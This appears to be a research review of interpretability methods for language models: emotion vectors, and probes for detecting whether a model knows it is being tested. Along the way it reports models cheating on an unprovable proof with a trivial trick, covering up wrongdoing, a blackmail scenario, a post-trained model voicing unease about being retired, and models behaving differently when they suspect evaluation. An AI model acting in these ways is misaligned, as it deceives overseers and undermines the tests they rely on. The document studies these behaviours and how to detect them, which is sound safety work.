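The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for something more lasting, a direction that would show a speaker's emotion throughout, even while the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gave a character's emotion, and fitted a logistic regression to pick the right emotion out of 15. On the 10% of dialogues they had held out, it did well:

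| The character's emotion in the dialogue | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 71% |
| Hidden | 76% |
| Unexpressed, on a neutral topic | 39% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 83% |

The researchers declined to treat the probe as a measure of lasting emotion, though these figures could easily have supported a claim that the model keeps track of hidden feelings. When they searched a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring texts contained little discernible emotion, and scores on natural text were very low overall. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

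The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues and would share any quirks, so they didn't reveal the problem. The ordinary emotion vectors had passed the test that this probe failed, since the natural passages that activated them most did illustrate the named emotions.

Even a vector that passes may be unreliable for single words. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that emotion vectors in a Gemma model reliably found emotional passages, but the highest-scoring token was often not where the emotion was. Coloured highlighting of single words, which Anthropic often uses to display its scores, therefore needs more caution than an average over a passage. All 171 vectors also scored higher on their own stories than on natural text, by at least 1.01 SD and a median of 2.08 SD, but the paper notes that this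 is expected because the vectors were built from those stories.

### The same vectors before and after post-training

Sonnet 4.5 began as a base model trained only to predict text, and post-training then turned it into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to score both versions at the colon before the reply. After post-training, scores were higher for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lower for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The researchers suggest that post-training moved the assistant away from flattery and hostility and towards a more measured manner.

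The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions. Suppose that gloom has a strength of 2 in both, but points along (0.8, 0.6) in the base model and along (1, 0) after post-training. A researcher who uses (1, 0) for both would get

$$\text{base: } 2 \times 0.8 = 1.6 \qquad\qquad \text{post-trained: } 2 \times 1 = 2.0$$

The score would suggest that the model had become gloomier, although only the direction had moved.

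The assumption is much safer here than for two separately trained models, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Sonnet 4.5's representations are stable across post-training. The replies also changed in a matching way. When asked about Anthropic possibly retiring the model, the base version wrote that it would accept the decision, while the post-trained version wrote of "something unsettling about obsolescence".

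However, the changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally challenging prompts (r = 0.90). A general change of manner would produce this pattern, but so would a constant shift, unrelated to emotion, in the activations at the colon. The researchers did not measure how far the directions themselves had moved. They could have done so by building a second set of vectors from the base model's activations on the same stories and comparing it with the first.

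### Emotions or the situations that go with them

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the method cannot distinguish an emotion from the situation that usually accompanies it. On this view, the model represents features of a situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories captures part of that representation. Steering with it can then change the model's behavior even though the model has no separate representation of desperation.

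Several of the study's results fit this account. The word "bankrupt", which describes a situation, is among those that the "desperate" vector most promotes. The "surprised" vector was highly active when the model noticed that a user had forgotten to attach a contract, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it might respond broadly to violated assumptions. In the dose comparison, activation of the "terrified" vector rose with the danger even though the user reported feeling great. However, the shared topics do partly separate emotions from situations, because the stories include a calm character and a desperate one facing the same kind of event. The separation is incomplete because the writer was free to add details such as a lost job or an impending arrest.

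Peiris also uses results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and some of these arguments are weaker. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" score rose during real attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof an anomaly for the emotional reading. But a person who believed in a wrong proof would be satisfied too, so this episode doesn't favour either reading.

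The argument from the lack of visible desperation is somewhat better. Peiris holds that if desperation caused the cheating, more desperation should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. People can act desperately while sounding composed, which weakens the point. Still, Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of "expression and behavior", and in the coding task steering with "desperate" changed the behaviour but not the expression.

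Peiris also points to the finding that positive emotion vectors made reckless actions, such as deleting files, more likely in Mythos Preview, while negative ones made them less likely. Yet desperation, a negative emotion, comes before cheating. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" reduced reckless actions just as one for paranoia did, and Peiris thinks both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. One could reply that fear and desperation have different effects, as they do in people. Peiris answers that the emotional account becomes very hard to refute if any emotion may have any effect. That is a fair objection unless the account's supporters state in advance which effect each emotion should have.

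Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which the model covered up wrongdoing. The card analyses these with SAE latents for things like concealment and avoiding suspicion, and reports no emotion scores. If the emotion scores were flat while those latents were active, an emotion-based monitor would miss the cover-up. That would be important, but it wouldn't establish what the "desperate" vector encodes when it is active. Sofroniew and colleagues already say that emotion representations are not the only causes of such behaviour.

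Minimal pairs that separate feelings from circumstances would test the vector's name more directly. One story could describe a surgeon who stays calm while a patient bleeds to death, and the other a man who panics about a moth in the room. If the "terrified" vector scored higher on the surgeon's story, "danger" would be the better label. The coming reply would still confound the score at the colon, so it would be best to measure it on the story itself.

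Sofroniew and colleagues accept part of the criticism. In a passage Peiris quotes, they write that the vectors may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings". They add that the vectors come from artificial stories and apply equally to the user, the assistant and fictional characters. They also say that the vectors don't show a lasting mood, although their methods may have missed a lasting state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also objects to the word "functional". It argues that sorting situations and shaping outputs is only a fragment of what emotions do in animals and people, and that human emotions don't have the uniform neural signatures that a single fixed vector suggests.

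### Emotion scores in a system card

A result in the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview shows most clearly why the names of emotion vectors need care. Anthropic had four Claude models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600, and measured the emotion vectors at the last token before the reply. Across the four models, preference correlated with arousal scores (the intensity of an emotion) at 0.35 to 0.43, and with valence scores (how pleasant the emotion is) at −0.14 to 0.22. "Enraged" was among the three emotions most closely associated with the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 preferred. Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement on preferred tasks, but not necessarily positive feeling. Taking the name literally would instead imply that Opus 4.6 likes tasks that enrage it.

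This differs from the earlier study, where "blissful" was associated with preferred activities. That study used different models and tasks, and it measured at a different position, on the words describing each activity. Whether one can say that the model "feels positive about what it prefers" therefore depends on where one measures. Anthropic isn't fully consistent about this, since elsewhere in the card it lists a correlation between preferences and valence as one reason for slightly more confidence in the model's self-reports.

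Another comparison in the card deals well with a similar ambiguity. Anthropic asked the models 450 questions about their own circumstances, such as how they feel about a conversation ending, and compared the emotion scores with those on messages from mildly distressed users. In most models, scores were similar on the two sets, with more sadness and less joy than on factual questions. Mythos Preview's sadness scores were clearly lower on the questions about itself than on the users' messages. It may represent its own situation less negatively than earlier models do, or it may represent users' distress more negatively. Anthropic therefore added a third set of prompts, demanding tasks, for reference. Mythos Preview's joy scores were nearly the same on these tasks as on the questions about itself, while other models' were notably higher on the tasks, which supports the first explanation.

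The researchers also had a language model rate the emotion expressed in each reply, to check whether the vector scores agreed with what the model wrote. The correlation between ratings and scores ranged from only 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. In some replies the vectors indicated negative emotion and the ratings didn't. In one, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and denied that this was distress. The rating was 1.2 out of 10, but the score for depression-related emotions was two standard deviations above its average. Anthropic found that such cases were mostly replies that described an emotion without expressing it. A description would still activate a vector built from stories, so these mismatches don't necessarily indicate hidden distress.

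The card's general claim is cautious. Anthropic treats the scores as a signal about "computational states which affect model outputs", and counts agreement between scores, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence that all three reflect something real. It does not treat the scores as evidence for or against subjective experience. The steering experiments support the general claim fairly well, and the claim would still be true if the "desperate" vector turned out to encode having no good options left.

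## Detecting awareness of being tested, where the truth is hidden

When researchers say that a model took a prompt for a test, nobody can check this by reading the prompt, because the claim is about how the model interpreted it. Reading the text is enough to check other claims, such as that a complaint is angry.

The obvious substitutes for a label all have flaws. A prompt's source is unreliable because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes send prompts that look like tests. Asking the model changes the input and may alert it to clues it had missed, and it may not answer honestly. Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it notices but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in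 which the last two measures moved in opposite directions. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test situations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate at which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

### The usual direction

Researchers therefore look for a direction in the activations, usually by taking the mean activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the mean on prompts that look like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:", but it subtracts the other way round, so a high score there means ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes pairs that ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, with the activations taken from the answers "yes" and "no".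 So two directions with the same name can come from texts that have little in common.

In all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It was much worse at predicting when a model would mention being tested. Over 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the direction's score and a judge's rating of the replies never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well. This is weak evidence against the direction, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies were rated zero, which left little variation to predict. However, steering activations towards the test side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model.

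### Tests and things that look like tests

Benchmark prompts differ from user messages in format as well as purpose. To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests:

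| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and user chats only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The output of the probe trained in the usual way tracked the format almost perfectly, so in Klein's terms the probe was extremely sensitive to a nuisance. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on its output.

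Devbunova counts the 94.5% as errors, which is right if the probe is supposed to detect where a prompt came from. But a model could reasonably take a multiple-choice question for a test, even if it began as a user's request. If Llama did, the probe correctly detected that. The figures in the last column look better, but each kind of prompt came from its own source, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style. We can't say which probe measures awareness better without knowing whether Llama took each prompt for a test.

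### The same tasks in 36 framings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the tasks identical and changed only the framing around them. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair gave one direction per model.

Noël rated models using 400 items labelled as testing or deployment, as earlier studies had done. A model's separation score is the largest distance, at any layer, between 0.5 and the AUROC for telling the two kinds of item apart. AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.28 both give a score of 0.22, so it doesn't matter which way the direction points.

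Three of the pairs share a test framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a monitored trial. They differ only in the description of ordinary use. These are their separation scores for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
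| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The agent framing would lead a researcher to conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while the chat framing would suggest that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Chaudhary and colleagues had published a positive relationship with size, and Manek had published a negative one. Both values lie within the range Noël found in one set of models.

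A correlation over four points could be noise, so Noël recomputed each pair's trend on separate halves of the 400 items. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using only half the items, so a pair's trend is largely reproducible on new items. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had both positive and negative trends, although 67% and 83% respectively were positive.

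The directions also differ between pairs of framings. Directions from the same framings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions would average close to zero, so the framings have something in common. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to this common part, 40% to the particular test framing and 32% to the particular ordinary-use framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for two directions with the same test framing, 0.59 for two with the same ordinary-use framing, and 0.27 for two that share neither.

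### How much of the score is about the model

Noël then used generalisability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, to estimate how much of the variation in separation scores comes from the models. An exam result depends on the student, on which questions the examiner chose, and on whether those questions suited that student. To separate similar influences on the scores, Noël measured all four Qwen2.5 models with all 36 pairs on four blocks of items, and split the variance of the results into parts.

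The model accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest was an interaction between model and framing, meaning that changing the framing changed how the models ranked and didn't just shift all their scores equally. The smallest model came first with 11 of the pairs and the largest with 14.

To estimate how reliable a ranking is, one can calculate

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{E}{kn}}$$

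for an average over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items. Here $M$ is the variance between models, $F$ is the interaction of model and framing, $I$ is the interaction of model and items, and $E$ is what remains. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable ranking, and 0.80 is a conventional target.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 45, 3 and 5. With one pair and one block, the result is 1/54, or about 0.02. Adding unlimited items removes the last two terms and leaves 1/46, which is still about 0.02. Ten pairs with one block give 1/(1 + 4.5 + 3 + 0.5), or 0.11. Noël's estimate for one pair was 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings.

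Nine pairs would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough without more items. The same calculation for OLMo-2 gave ten pairs.

The 0.8% figure comes from four models and isn't a general fact about probes. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. The share also depends on how varied the framings are, and Noël designed these to differ. But the interaction between model and framing was larger than the model's own share in all three families, so a ranking based on one pair is untrustworthy.

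Results also depend on processing details that published descriptions often leave out, including which layers were included, whether blank tokens were dropped and how line breaks were stored. When Noël added 12 reasonable versions of these choices to the analysis, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single share.

### A direction with nothing about tests in it

The 400 items have the same weakness as Devbunova's benchmark prompts. The items labelled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices" in the testing items and "write" in the deployment items.

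Noël checked what this does to a published direction, which Manek had built from 204 questions by subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other. Noël gave each question's difference a random sign before averaging:

$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, (a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

The random signs remove whatever consistently distinguishes the two answers, so the resulting directions should contain nothing about being tested. Across four models and two prompt formats, their average separation score was still 70% to 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and these directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

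This is partly because the score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. If a meaningless direction has AUROCs of 0.45, 0.62 and 0.31 at three layers, the distances are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.19, and the score is 0.19. Noise can only raise a meaningless direction's score. The two kinds of item also differ along so many dimensions that a random direction will usually separate them somewhat.

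A published score can still contain real information if it is well above the scores of meaningless directions. With the threshold set at two standard deviations, one of the four models passed with one prompt format and two others passed with the other, so none passed with both.

Noël recommends that researchers use many framings, pair every test framing with every ordinary-use framing, and report the score for each pair instead of a summary. Noël also recommends reporting the score of a meaningless direction under the same rules and stating all processing choices in full. This is good advice, and most of it takes little work, since building another direction requires no training.

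### Comparing models and comparing inputs

Noël's analysis of variance is about ranking models, so it doesn't imply that only 0.8% of the difference between two inputs is real. When a researcher scores two prompts along one direction in one model, the framing is the same for both, so a change in framing can't explain the difference between their scores.

The angle between directions matters when comparing inputs, because directions built from different framings can rank the same two prompts differently. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.37, 0.93) have a cosine of 0.37. Prompts with activation vectors (3, 0) and (2, 2) score 3 and 2 along the first direction, but 1.1 and 2.6 along the second. If the difference between two prompts' activations were equally likely to point any way, these directions, which are 68 degrees apart, would disagree about the order 38% of the time (68/180).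 Real differences aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower, but a researcher can measure it by scoring the same prompts along several directions. If a ranking holds for nearly all of them, it doesn't depend on one choice of words.

Even if the framings agree, the directions may all be responding to the same irrelevant feature. For example, if every direction responds partly to multiple-choice formatting, the multiple-choice prompt will get a higher test score on all of them. The word-count result therefore applies to comparisons of inputs as much as to comparisons of models.

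### Reading activations as sentences

The natural language autoencoders mentioned earlier avoid the choice of framing, because they describe an activation vector in words instead of scoring it along a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model under study, one for describing and one for rebuilding. Training reduces the squared distance between the original vector $h$ and the rebuilt one:

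$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description and $R$ is the copy that rebuilds the vector. Both copies start by learning from summaries that another Claude model wrote, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

To test a transcript for awareness, the researchers pick 50 random tokens from the model's response and have another language model grade the description of each one. If any description refers to an evaluation, they count the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

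They had no true labels to compare these results with, so they changed things that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

Test transcripts generally scored higher than transcripts of ordinary use. Only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tried, though some differences were small enough to be noise. One rewrite turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

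The rewriting changes format as well as realism, so it can't fully separate whether the model suspects a test from whether it recognizes an exam question. The grader's instructions are meant to separate the two by excluding descriptions that only mention an exam format.

In the third check, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction built from a prompt that says the model is being tested. In all six evaluations, the measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This is the least convincing of the three checks, because a system that describes activations should mention tests when a "being tested" direction is added to them, whether or not the steering made the model aware of being tested.

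The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes over details, and claims that recur at several tokens over isolated ones. Their rule for transcripts goes against this advice, because it counts a transcript as aware if just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. Even if only one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary coding sessions suggests such mistakes are rare there, but they might be more common on unusual prompts.

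The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens it examined, out of several thousand, seldom fell on the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it only for comparing conditions. If it counts 20% of transcripts as aware, the true share could be higher or lower.

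### A model trained to mark its tests

Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to reveal whether it believed it was being tested. This made it a model organism, which is a model built to have a known property that researchers can study. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 artificial documents describing the X100, a fictional series of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model then began to discuss tests and the sign at length in its reasoning. To stop this, they trained it further on responses with such remarks removed from the reasoning but the § kept in the answer.

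The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt told the model that it was an X100, with and without a statement about evaluation:

| Prompts | No statement | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user messages (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
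| Simulated office scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

One sentence can almost eliminate the sign on an exam, so the sign doesn't just mark exam formats. But it captures only part of what people mean by awareness of being tested. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that a question looked like a test question (a correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less common where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to test it (a correlation of −0.09). In the office scenarios, it rarely appeared even when the model had been told about the evaluation.

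Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model, so that none could learn what § meant. Four were differences between the mean activations on statements about testing and on statements about ordinary use. One of these used the 16 pairs of statements mentioned earlier, another used four of those pairs, the third used a single pair from Anthropic, and the fourth used a single pair of the researchers' own. The other six probes came from the original model's reasoning on 800 prompts. A language model marked sentences in that reasoning that suggested the user was testing the model, or that described the question as looking like a test. The researchers contrasted the activation just before each marked sentence with activations before similar sentences from reasoning that never mentioned tests. They did this for each kind of sentence separately and for both together, and each time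 built one probe as a difference of means and another as a fitted classifier.

They chose the layers using the original model's remarks, then tested whether each probe could predict the sign before it appeared. These are the AUROCs just before the model starts to reason, for the direction from 16 pairs and for the best probe at that position, a difference of means that used both kinds of remark:

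| Prompts | 16 pairs of statements | Both kinds of remark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| Real user messages (WildChat) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Hypothetical harmful tasks (Triggers) | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The high figures for the reasoning problems mean little because the first word of those prompts, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign by itself with an AUROC of 0.973. The 0.794 on user messages is more impressive, but the same probe was near chance on the last two sets, and its median of 0.661 was below 0.692, the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions at the same position. The four differences of means between statements had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

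Two other kinds of tool did not do much better. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation pushes the model towards, reached a median of 0.717 with the best of 22 word-based scores. Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders. This model would be a valuable test of them because it comes with the labels that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lacked.

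The direction from 16 pairs was much better for steering than for reading. Adding it raised the rate of § on user messages from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.9%. So the direction affects something the model uses to determine whether to add the sign, but its score on an unmodified prompt barely predicts whether the sign will appear.

These results come from one model, and its training may have moved the relevant directions from where they were in the original model. That would make every probe built on the original less accurate, even if the information was easy to read in the new model. A probe trained on the sign itself would show whether that information is present before the model starts to reason.
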